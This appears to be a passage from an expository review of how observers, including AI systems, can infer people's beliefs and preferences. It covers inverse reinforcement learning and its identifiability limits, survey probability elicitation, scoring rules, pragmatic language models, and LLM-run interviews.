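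Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward. The woman with the umbrella might hate getting wet and plan well, or love getting wet and plan terribly. Her behaviour alone cannot rule out either explanation, or any other. An assistant that must choose a policy for her without knowing her reward function has no safe choice, because every policy does at least half as badly as the worst case on some reward function.

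The natural reply is that loving rain and planning terribly is a silly explanation, and that an observer should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that simplicity does not help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation that fits must produce the person's policy when the planner runs on the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly longer than the policy:

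- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every sensible explanation of a person's actions also has a counterpart with the opposite reward function and a planner that tries to minimise reward. The counterpart makes the same predictions and is about equally complex, since it only adds two minus signs. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether a person is pursuing their goals or systematically defeating them.

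These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a reward function take only a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it has to specify that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proofs alone show that simplicity does not single out the sensible explanation.

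The theorem is about rewards, but Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the causes of bad planning, and the one-line proof works for beliefs too. If the planner takes a belief and a reward function as inputs and is allowed to ignore both, any belief fits any behaviour. The problem is less severe for an observer who can assume that the person plans rationally, because the woman's umbrella then at least rules out every combination in which p is less than c/L. The result about simplicity applies less directly to beliefs, because it compares planners and rewards, not rival beliefs held by people who plan in the same way. A preference for simple explanations might still count against a bizarre belief.

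The same action can fit opposite beliefs even when both beliefs are ordinary. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a woman playing poker who holds three kings and two tens. Only one hand her opponent could hold would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold and let him win. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and thinks, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win, but both lead her to call. Watching her play when she already knows his hand would help us tell which is true, but only if she would want the same thing then.

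### Assumptions that make inference possible

People regularly infer what others believe and want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others probably want and how sensibly they act, and that an AI system would need some of these assumptions too. The question is which ones are true and strong enough to be useful.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume as little as possible about people's biases. In one of their examples, a student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the time needed and wanted to finish early. A model that assumes noisy rationality cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the time needed and wanted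 to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If an AI system attributes the behaviour to a weakness for immediate pleasure, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which rules out explanations that use a new planner for every task. This is not enough, because someone who always minimises the opposite reward also plans consistently. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks, as in Reddy and colleagues' work on internal models, or that the person is close to optimal.

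Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people moving around a grid. Some of these people had simple false beliefs, such as being overconfident that a move would have its most likely result. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner and match the observed behaviour. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias did. But the neural network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, which hurt the estimates far more than the learning helped them. Better neural networks might change that, but the method would still need the assumptions, and the researchers themselves doubt that people have the same biases in very different tasks. They recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

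A false belief can also make a person's preferences easier to see, if the observer knows about the belief. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two prizes lie past a hole. A rational person walks away whichever prize is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the prizes. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize they prefer.

Economists have found assumptions that work with real decisions. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) studies New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The decision depends partly on how likely the judge thinks a defendant is to miss a court date. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, but she may also think detention is very harmful, or have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the data. The data also show missed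 court dates only for the defendants the judge released.

Rambachan proves that any pattern of release decisions is consistent with the judge having accurate beliefs if everything about a defendant may affect what the judge wants, or if there is no limit on what detained defendants might have done if released. He therefore assumes that some characteristics affect only the judge's beliefs. For instance, a researcher might allow that a judge treats defendants differently because of their race, but assume that a history of missed court dates matters to her only as a sign of risk. He also sets a limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court if released. New York assigns judges to cases almost at random, so they see similar defendants, and the defendants whom lenient judges release provide evidence about those whom stricter judges detain.

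Rambachan uses facts that change the belief but not the stakes, the reverse of the umbrella experiment. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 40% of whom miss court, and detains another group of the same race, at most 25% of whom would have missed it. If her beliefs are accurate, no private information and no preferences that satisfy the first restriction can make those decisions sensible.

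Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind between 2008 and 2013, a figure repeated in the published version (Rambachan, 2024). These judges' beliefs appear to have varied too little between the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants. This is some of the best evidence that actions can reveal false beliefs outside a laboratory, but it depends on the first restriction. A judge with accurate beliefs could fail the test if she detained people to punish them for having missed court dates, regardless of what she expected them to do next.

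### What a wrong model of the person costs

No set of assumptions about people will be exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the assumptions affect what we infer. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this for rewards. They find that small errors in the assumptions can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that under some conditions small errors have only small effects.

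In the bad case, the person's behaviour is extremely close to the observer's model in every situation and for every possible reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. The behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to see, so Hong and colleagues think this case is unlikely to arise in practice.

The good case needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a higher value for some part of the reward makes an action less attractive, an even higher value must not make it attractive again. Then

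expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average divergence between the person's policy and the model

Here k is a constant that measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also apply this to people with false beliefs about what their actions do. If Δ is the largest gap between the person's internal model and the one the observer assumes, the divergence is at most

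2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount on future rewards. The error therefore shrinks to zero as the observer's account of the person's beliefs improves. However, the guarantee is very loose when people plan far ahead. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies Δ by 80,000.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. They simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong on a grid, and others who misjudged the thrusters in Lunar Lander. In both simulations, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from ten real players, who tended not to allow properly for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the observer's model moved from near-perfect play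 towards that policy.

These results are about errors in rewards, and Hong and colleagues set identifiability aside by assuming that enough is known to single out the true reward. The equivalent for beliefs would be an observer who is wrong about what a person wants. In the umbrella example with varying stakes, the resulting error is proportionate. An observer who misjudges c/L by 0.1 at the point where the woman changes her mind will misjudge p by 0.1. But errors may not stay small in longer tasks, where a belief affects a series of choices.

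*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a person's behaviour can differ from each of the standard models, including noisy rationality, before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the conditions that keep the error in that reward below a chosen threshold. These results help an observer who knows roughly how people depart from the model, but they cannot reveal the departure. The algorithm may not give any warning either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method with the wrong model of behaviour still produces a well-defined reward, but that reward need not be the person's own.

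Recent work has identified two more ways the model can be wrong. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider records that leave out something the decision-maker saw. A doctor may choose a treatment because a patient looks grey and short of breath, but if nobody writes that down, a good decision will look like a poor one. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. This could stop an observer from blaming a strange preference or a false belief when the doctor knew more than the record shows. The other mistake is to treat a person's policy as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including that of Reddy and colleagues, do this, although people often learn while someone is observing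 them.

### Beliefs that leave no trace in action

Even an observer with a perfect model of someone's preferences and planning will miss some of their beliefs. If two beliefs make every observed action equally likely, then by Bayes' rule, seeing those actions does not change the beliefs' relative probabilities. Suppose a woman is almost perfectly rational, and taking her umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. She will take it whether she thinks the chance is 30% or 90%, so her actions will not distinguish those beliefs until the stakes change. She also has many beliefs that affect none of the choices anyone sees her make, such as how much it rained in her town a century ago.

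Other beliefs would affect her choices, but only in situations that she has not yet met. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a result of this kind for AI systems, though the mathematics applies to anyone who maximises expected utility. They imagine a medical system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects its usual patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the underlying causes fit everything the system has done so far, and it could have either. In one, the first treatment has an 80% chance of a good outcome for the new patients and the second has 20%. In the other, the first has 40% and the second has 80%. An observer who has watched the system treat only its usual patients cannot tell which treatment it will choose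 for the new ones. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice, and that this is more likely if that blood pressure was common among the earlier patients.

A constraint can also hide a belief. Someone who does not own an umbrella will leave home without one even if she expects rain. Seeing her without an umbrella is therefore no evidence of what she expects, but an observer who does not know she lacks one may conclude that she expects a dry day.

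Habit can mislead an observer even more, because the observer may count each repetition as new evidence. Suppose a woman always keeps an umbrella in her bag and never thinks about it. An observer assumes that she decides afresh each morning, and that she is twice as likely to carry it if she believes the local climate is wet. After ten mornings, the observer will have multiplied the odds that she believes this by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, although none of those mornings was evidence about her belief.

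An audience can even make a person act against what they believe. A weather forecaster who has promised her viewers sunshine may leave her umbrella at home after seeing a new forecast of rain, because she would rather get wet than look foolish. Her choice makes sense to an observer who knows that carrying the umbrella would embarrass her, but the observer cannot easily measure how much she wants to avoid that embarrassment. Watching her when she thinks she is alone might reveal whether she expects rain, but if she knows the observer is there, the observer is part of the audience.

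## How beliefs are learned by asking

A woman carrying an umbrella may put the chance of rain at 30% or at 90%, and an observer who can't tell which can ask her. Asking can also reveal beliefs about situations a person has never been in. In the 1990s, the Survey of Economic Expectations asked American workers for the percent chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months. It then asked how likely it was that, if they did, their next job would be at least as good.

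Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, explains how to combine workers' answers about their chance of losing their job and their chance of then finding another as good. Someone who answers 20% and 40% implies a 20% × 60% = 12% chance of losing their job and ending up in a worse one. In 3,561 responses, older workers thought they were less likely to lose their jobs, but also less likely to find another as good, so the combined figure did not vary with age. It would be hard to learn this from what the workers did, because two people could save the same amount for bad times even if one thought a job loss was likely but a good replacement easy to find, and the other thought the reverse.

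People can also state general beliefs directly. Someone who holds the valve theory of the thermostat can explain it in a sentence, while an observer would have to know what temperature they wanted and watch them use the dial to infer it. Some beliefs, such as the belief that there are infinitely many prime numbers, are so abstract that they may never affect an action anyone sees.

A listener has to estimate what a person believes from their answer. Somebody chooses the question, the person interprets it and recalls or works out an answer, and the listener interprets the words or number they give. People can misjudge or misreport their own beliefs, but even a careful and honest answer can mislead a listener who misunderstands one of these steps.

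### Asking for a probability

For much of the twentieth century, economists were taught to believe what people do, not what they say. Sociologists and psychologists did ask people about their expectations, but usually had them answer in words. For example, the General Social Survey, a major American survey, asked about losing one's job and offered the answers "very likely", "fairly likely", "not too likely" and "not at all likely". The Current Population Survey asked women whether they expected to have more children and allowed only "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Surveys about plans to buy a car asked for a yes or no answer.

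In 1966, the economist Thomas Juster pointed out that a yes or no answer about whether someone intends to buy something doesn't show how likely they think they are to buy it. A person who says they intend to buy a car may only mean that the chance is high enough to make "yes" a better answer than "no". If 100 families each have a 40% chance of buying one, all of them may say no, but about 40 will buy one. Juster gave people a scale that attached a number to each phrase, from "practically certain (99 in 100)" down to "almost no chance (1 in 100)". He found that these answers predicted purchases better than yes or no answers did.

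Market researchers took up the idea, but about 25 years passed before economists used it widely. Many large surveys now ask for a "percent chance" between 0 and 100. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which began in 2013, asks people to divide 100% among ten ranges of inflation and deflation. Their answers show how uncertain they are, which a best guess does not. Two people may both expect inflation of 3%, but one may be almost sure it will be between 2% and 4%, while the other thinks 10% is quite possible.

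People answer such questions at least as often as traditional verbal questions, and they use the whole scale, although sceptics told Manski that people would refuse to answer or would only ever say 0, 50 or 100. They usually round to a multiple of 5 or 10, so an observer should not read much into the difference between 30% and 32%. Some people may not have a precise probability in mind, and in his earlier paper Manski suggests letting them give a range.

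Psychologists have disagreed about whether people think in numbers. Alf Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people reason in words and that researchers should collect their expectations in words too. Later studies found that most people prefer to express their own beliefs in words but to receive other people's as numbers. In one of these studies, nearly everyone was willing to give numbers when the situation called for it. Researchers can also check whether a person's numerical answers are consistent. If someone says there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of heavy rain, at least one answer must be wrong.

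The wording of a question affects what people think about when they answer it. The Michigan Survey of Consumers asks whether "prices in general" will go up. While designing their own survey, researchers at the New York Fed asked people to think aloud as they answered the Michigan question. Some took it to be about inflation, while others thought about the things they bought themselves. In a larger online study, people who focused on their own spending tended to expect bigger price rises, and the researchers suspected they were remembering large, frequent increases, such as those for food or petrol. When the question used the word "inflation", people thought less about a few striking prices and more about the general cost of living, so the New York Fed's survey uses that word.

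A listener who did not know this could make a mistake much like Bob's in the hospital. Two people might agree about inflation but give different numbers because one was thinking about petrol. The listener would conclude that they disagreed about the economy.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Surveys rarely pay people for accurate answers, but researchers running laboratory experiments often do, using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people maximise their expected payment by reporting the probability they actually believe. A common version deducts the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

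Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.7 chance of rain. The table shows what he can expect from three possible reports:

| Report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The last column is 0.7 times the penalty if it rains plus 0.3 times the penalty if it stays dry. More generally, if his belief is p and he reports r, then

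expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

He cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects his own uncertainty. The other term is zero when he reports exactly what he believes and positive otherwise.

Squaring the distance between the report and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the distance itself, someone who believed the chance of rain was 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Anyone who thought rain more likely than not would have an incentive to claim to be certain of it.

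The squared rule gives only a weak incentive near the truth. Reporting 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, which is ten cents if the largest penalty is $10. A careful person has a reason to be honest but little reason to work out whether the answer is 0.7 or 0.6.

The rule also works only if the person is neutral about risk. Suppose the man starts with $100 and pays $100 times the penalty. If he reports 0.7, he will keep $91 if it rains and $51 if it does not, or $79 on average. If he reports 0.5, he will keep $75 either way. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer the certain $75, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he had no idea whether it would rain.

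A scoring rule can bring back the problem that asking was meant to solve. The woman in the earlier example thinks the chance of rain is 0.25, but a dollar is worth three times as much to her when it rains because she needs taxis. A penalty on a rainy day therefore hurts her three times as much, so she does best to report 0.5. Her report, like her umbrella purchases, makes her look like someone who believes the chance is 0.5, because a paid report is also a choice with consequences.

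Manski gives a more basic reason why surveys do not use scoring rules. Scoring an answer requires checking what happened, and survey researchers usually can't do that. Some beliefs can't be checked by anyone. For example, if a worker keeps her job, nobody can find out whether the job she would have found after losing it would have been as good.

### How words become probabilities

Most of what people say about their beliefs contains no numbers. To use "it will probably rain" as evidence of what a speaker believes, a listener needs to estimate how likely the speaker would be to say those words given each belief they might hold, just as an observer does for an action.

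One way to interpret words like "likely" is to measure how people use them. Manski cites studies from 1967 onwards that found large differences between people. In the earliest, Lichtenstein and Newman asked people to assign a probability to each phrase in a long list. The average for "likely" was about 0.72, but individual answers ran from 0.25 to 0.99. Someone who hears "likely" from a stranger should therefore raise their estimate but leave it fairly uncertain. Knowing how the speaker uses the word would help, though the same person may use it differently for different events. Juster's scale avoids much of this problem by printing a number beside each phrase.

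A listener can also reason about why the speaker chose certain words and not others. Suppose a forecaster can call rain "possible", "likely" or "almost certain". Taken literally, "possible" fits any chance above zero, "likely" any chance above 50%, and "almost certain" any chance above 90%. Before the forecaster speaks, the listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to believe that the chance of rain is 30%, 60% or 95%.

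A speaker who believes the chance of rain is either 30%, 60% or 95% says that rain is "likely". A listener who considers only the literal meaning will rule out 30% and give the other two beliefs equal probability. But if the speaker had believed 95%, she could have said "almost certain", which would have been more informative. Her choice of "likely" is therefore evidence that she believes 60%.

The Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of communication from cognitive science, turns this reasoning into a calculation. For a belief b and an utterance u, it has three steps:

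- literal listener: L₀(b | u) ∝ P(b) if u is true of b, and 0 otherwise
- speaker: S(u | b) ∝ exp(β × log L₀(b | u)), which is L₀(b | u) to the power β
- pragmatic listener: L₁(b | u) ∝ S(u | b) × P(b)

The speaker line applies noisy rationality to word choice. The speaker tends to choose words that would lead a literal listener to the right belief, and β controls how reliably she does so. The pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the words to what she meant, as an observer does from actions in inverse planning.

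In the example, if a word is true of the forecaster's belief, the literal listener gives that belief a probability of 1/3 after hearing "possible", 1/2 after "likely" and 1 after "almost certain". With β = 1, a forecaster who believes the chance is 95% says "likely" only 27% of the time, because "almost certain" is more informative. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% says "likely" 60% of the time. After hearing "likely", the pragmatic listener therefore assigns a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.27), or 69%, to her believing that the chance is 60%. With β = 3, this probability rises to 88%.

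The accuracy of this inference depends on the model of the speaker. If the forecaster says "likely" out of habit whenever the chance is above 50%, her choice of words does not distinguish the two beliefs, and the correct figure is 50%. The original framework assumes the speaker knows the true state of the world, so the listener learns about the world from her words. To learn what a speaker who may be mistaken believes, the listener has to replace the true state with the speaker's belief, as the equations above do.

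### Telling someone what to do, or what is true

Jeon and colleagues' scheme could interpret a request such as "go to the noodle shop", but not a statement such as "it's open". *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models both. It concerns rewards rather than beliefs, but it shows how a listener can use the difference between an instruction and a description.

In their game, a guide helps tourists choose mushrooms. Each mushroom's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its pattern. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid pattern 0 and stripes −1. The guide can give an instruction, such as "pick the spotted red one", or a description, such as "green is worth 2". Without further reasoning, a tourist given an instruction follows it if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random, while a tourist given a description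 tends to pick the mushrooms that are worth most according to it.

The best thing to say depends on how many patches the tourist will visit before getting more advice. The researchers call this number the horizon, H. A helpful guide tries to maximise

(1/H) × value of the tourist's pick in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average value in future patches

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one, and the guide is choosing between the two sentences above. With the instruction, the tourist earns 1 point. With the description, the tourist earns −0.67 on average, because nothing in the patch is green and the tourist has to guess. In a random later patch, the tourist averages only 0.25 points with the instruction and 1.28 with the description. The instruction is therefore better for one or two patches, but over three the description averages 0.63 points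 per patch against the instruction's 0.50.

A listener can use this to work out how broadly a sentence applies. An instruction suggests that the guide is thinking about this patch, so the listener should not generalise much from it. A description suggests that the guide is thinking further ahead. The researchers' most flexible listener does not know the horizon and estimates it together with the rewards:

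L₁(rewards | patch, utterance) ∝ Σ S(utterance | rewards, patch, H) × P(H) × P(rewards)

The sum runs over the possible horizons.

Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 online participants. Each participant chose an instruction or a description from a menu for each of 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. Participants mostly chose instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch, and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. The researchers then measured how well each model listener would do in new patches after hearing one utterance. The literal listener earned 0.79 points per patch, the two that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, and the one that estimated the horizon earned 0.94. A listener who knew all the rewards would have earned 1.75.

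Being told the horizon gave 0.93, and, surprisingly, estimating it worked slightly better. Participants did not follow the theory exactly even when the experimenters controlled the horizon, so a listener who trusted the stated horizon was a little too confident about why participants had spoken.

Participants also departed from the theory, in which a guide who only wants the tourist to choose well should sometimes exaggerate, for instance by claiming that spots are worth 2. Participants regularly chose the true description instead, although it would have earned the tourist less. This is encouraging for belief inference because it suggests that people use descriptions partly to report what is true, not only to influence what the listener does.

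An instruction, like an action, is ambiguous evidence of what someone believes because it also depends on what she wants. "Take an umbrella" may mean that the speaker expects rain, or that she thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. "It will probably rain" depends much more on her beliefs. Sumers and colleagues did not test such statements, but they list descriptions of how actions change the world as a possible extension. One such description, "The dial controls how fast the heat comes in," would reveal the valve theory directly.

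### Letting a language model choose the questions

A survey designer has to decide in advance what to ask everyone, but a language model can choose each question after reading the previous answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues call this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025).

They first give a language model a description of what it needs to learn and the conversation so far, and ask it to write the question whose answer would reveal the most. They tried open questions, yes-or-no questions and invented examples for the person to judge. They then give a model the finished conversation and ask it for the probability that the person would say yes to each new case. They used GPT-4, a 2023 model, for both steps.

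The model chooses questions using its own judgement, without calculating how informative each one would be. Suppose a user believes either that email addresses can contain a plus sign or that they can't. Asking whether "jane@example.com" is valid won't reveal which, because the user will say yes in either case. Asking about "jane+shop@example.com" is more informative, because the answer depends on which belief the user holds. Li and colleagues suggest that later versions could represent the model's uncertainty explicitly, which would allow it to compare questions in this way.

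They tested GATE on 388 people, who each spent up to five minutes answering questions, labelling examples or writing a description of what they wanted. The tests covered three subjects:

- which of 16 online articles a person would like to read
- in which of 28 situations a person thinks it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread
- which of 54 strings a person thinks are properly formatted email addresses

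The first two tasks are about preferences and moral views. The email task is closest to beliefs, and the researchers chose it partly because a teacher may need to know what a student already understands. They compared the model's predictions with each person's own judgements, not with the official rules for email addresses. This is the right comparison for learning beliefs because the model must also predict a person's mistakes.

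Open questions did significantly better than descriptions users wrote themselves in the article and email tasks, and about as well in the bread task. In the article task, they also beat two methods that asked people to label existing articles. People generally found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less. Their judgements of the test cases were similar whether or not they had talked to the model first, so there was little sign that the questions had changed their minds.

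The results are weaker than this summary suggests, especially for beliefs. In the email task, only the version that invented addresses for people to judge was significantly better than asking nothing. Much of GATE's advantage came from learning quickly. After the full five minutes, it was still usually ahead, but not always by a statistically significant margin.

The main measure is also flawed, because it favours methods that make the model confident, even excessively so. If the model gave a 0.8 probability that someone would accept an address, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they did not. This is another form of the distance penalty from the rain example. A model whose estimate is 0.7 would get a better expected score by reporting 1. On another measure, based only on how well the model ranks the cases, the methods followed the same general pattern, but the gains were smaller and harder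 to distinguish from chance.

### Interviews run by language models

GATE's conversations were short, and the researchers knew what they wanted to predict. Social scientists have begun to use language models for longer interviews, in which people explain their views in their own words. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built an open-source platform that can interview thousands of people. They present interviews as a complement to inferring preferences from choices, and note that open questions prime people less than a fixed list of answers. This matters for beliefs because a list can suggest an answer that a person would never have thought of.

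According to a summary reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *AI Can Carry out Qualitative Research at Unprecedented Scale*, sociology PhD students who read transcripts from the platform judged the interviews about as good as an average human expert's. The study included no human interviews for comparison.

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human interviewer or a language model with 7 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models. Both followed the same guide to ask about times when students had needed help with their studies. Students knew whether their interviewer was a human or an AI.

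The median interview lasted about 28 minutes with a human and 29 with the model, but the model asked 31 questions on average and the humans asked 14. The model took about 3 seconds to write a question, while the humans took 39. Students wrote 65% more text in total to the model than to the humans. Their answers to the model were shorter, at 112 characters instead of 150, but this difference was not statistically significant.

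It is less clear that the model learned more. Two coders rated the specificity of a sample of answers on a five-point scale. Answers given to the model averaged 3.6, and answers given to the human interviewers averaged 3.8. With so few participants, the study could not rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the model skipped a total of 22 questions, while nobody skipped a question from a human. Students may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of its follow-ups, since seven of its interviews reached the limit of 44 questions. The researchers discarded four interviews from the first day because the model had malfunctioned. None of these measures tests whether a listener could estimate the students' beliefs more accurately from one set of transcripts than from the other.

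*AInterviewer* (2026) warns that researchers may not be able to compare answers if they cannot control how the model words its questions. Asking about "inflation" instead of "prices in general" was enough to change people's expectations, and a model may introduce many such differences without anyone noticing. A long interview may also make people think harder about a subject, which could change the belief it was meant to measure.

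Someone still has to interpret the answers. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked for more detail and sorted the answers into categories during the conversation. If a chatbot like this misreads an answer, the error can affect both the record of what the person believes and the next question it asks.

In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (first titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and gave each transcript to a language model, which then predicted how that person would answer other questions. According to the revised abstract, these agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 83% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. Agents given only demographic facts,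 such as age and sex, reached 74%.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers calculated these percentages by dividing each agent's accuracy by the accuracy with which the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A score of 83% therefore does not mean that an agent got 83% of the answers right. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, an agent that scored 83% would match about 66% of that person's answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier version of the results, which gave 85% for interviews and about 70% for demographics.

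Interviews therefore added 9 percentage points to what a model could predict from demographic facts. Agents built from earlier survey answers scored 82%, almost as well as those built from interviews, and agents built from both scored only 86%. The survey covers attitudes and behaviour as well as beliefs, so these figures do not measure how well the agents predicted beliefs alone. An agent may also match a person's answer because most similar people give it, which would be little help in finding the one fact that Alice has missed about Charlie.

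### Recovering a belief from a chain of judgements

People often have beliefs that they would struggle to state. Someone may have a good sense of how long films run or how much films earn without being able to describe the whole distribution. In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Griffiths and Kalish (2005) studied chains of learners, each learning from evidence produced by the one before. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the chain eventually reveals the prior that the learners share. An experimenter can apply this result to one person by using each answer to generate the evidence for the next question.

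Suppose a man new to a city thinks that 80% of its bus routes are slow and 20% are fast. He expects a long wait 90% of the time on a slow route and 20% of the time on a fast one. An experimenter wants to learn the 80% figure without asking him for it directly. She shows him one wait, long or short, from an unnamed route and asks whether the route is slow or fast. If he says "fast", she generates the next wait as though it came from a fast route, presents it as a wait on a different route, and asks again.

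Suppose the man chooses each answer with its posterior probability. He says "slow" 95% of the time after a long wait and 33% of the time after a short one. If the experimenter starts with a wait from a fast route, the probability that his first answer is "slow" is 46%. The probability rises to 65%, 74%, 77% and 79% over his next four answers and approaches 80%, his prior probability for "slow".

This works because the prior reproduces itself. Write h for a hypothesis, such as "slow", and d for the evidence, such as a long wait. If his answers already follow the prior P(h), then the waits the experimenter generates from them occur exactly as often as he would expect, with probability P(d). His next answers then have the distribution

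Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h)

where the sum is over the possible waits. A chain that starts somewhere else moves towards this distribution, provided that no answer traps it.

The result depends on how the man answers. If he always gave the more probable answer, he would say "slow" after every long wait and "fast" after every short one, and the chain would settle at 67% instead of 80%. The experimenter also has to generate waits the way the man expects them to occur. If he is wrong about how often slow routes have long waits, she needs to use his mistaken figure, which she may not know.

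*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) applied the method to everyday events. For instance, the researchers told participants how much money a film had made so far and asked how much it would make in total. They used each prediction to generate the partial figure for a later question. The predictions at the end of the chains suggested that individuals knew a lot about how such quantities vary. Those final predictions did not fit a rival theory that each person remembers only a few examples of each kind of event and predicts from those.

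This is one of the few methods here designed to measure what people believe about the world rather than what they want. It needs many answers about the same kind of event, so it is better suited to learning what someone thinks films usually earn than to learning whether they think a particular noodle shop is open today.

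## Where answers depart from beliefs

We can learn whether a woman believes the noodle shop is open by asking her, if she has a belief about it, can put it into words and has no reason to say anything else. Even then, a badly designed question can distort her answer, or we can misunderstand it.

### Beliefs that people cannot report

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. People are sometimes unaware of something that influenced them, or even that their response has changed. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by working out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking inside their own minds.

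*What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes a well-known study in which researchers posing as market researchers asked passers-by in a mall to compare four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the stockings' position.

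Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-hand pair because the knit was finer. She may sincerely believe the knit was finer, but she may have formed that belief only when someone asked her to explain her choice. If so, an observer who assumes the belief caused the choice is wrong, because the choice came first.

The shoppers failed to report a cause of their choice, which is different from failing to report a belief, such as whether it will rain. The study therefore does not show that people are ignorant of their own beliefs. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) develops this reply, arguing that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to, especially if they talk while they work on a task. Their reports become unreliable when they have to explain their behaviour afterwards, or when they are asked about something they never paid attention to, such as the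 position of a pair of stockings. A listener should therefore ask the shopper what she is noticing while she compares the pairs, rather than ask her later why she chose one.

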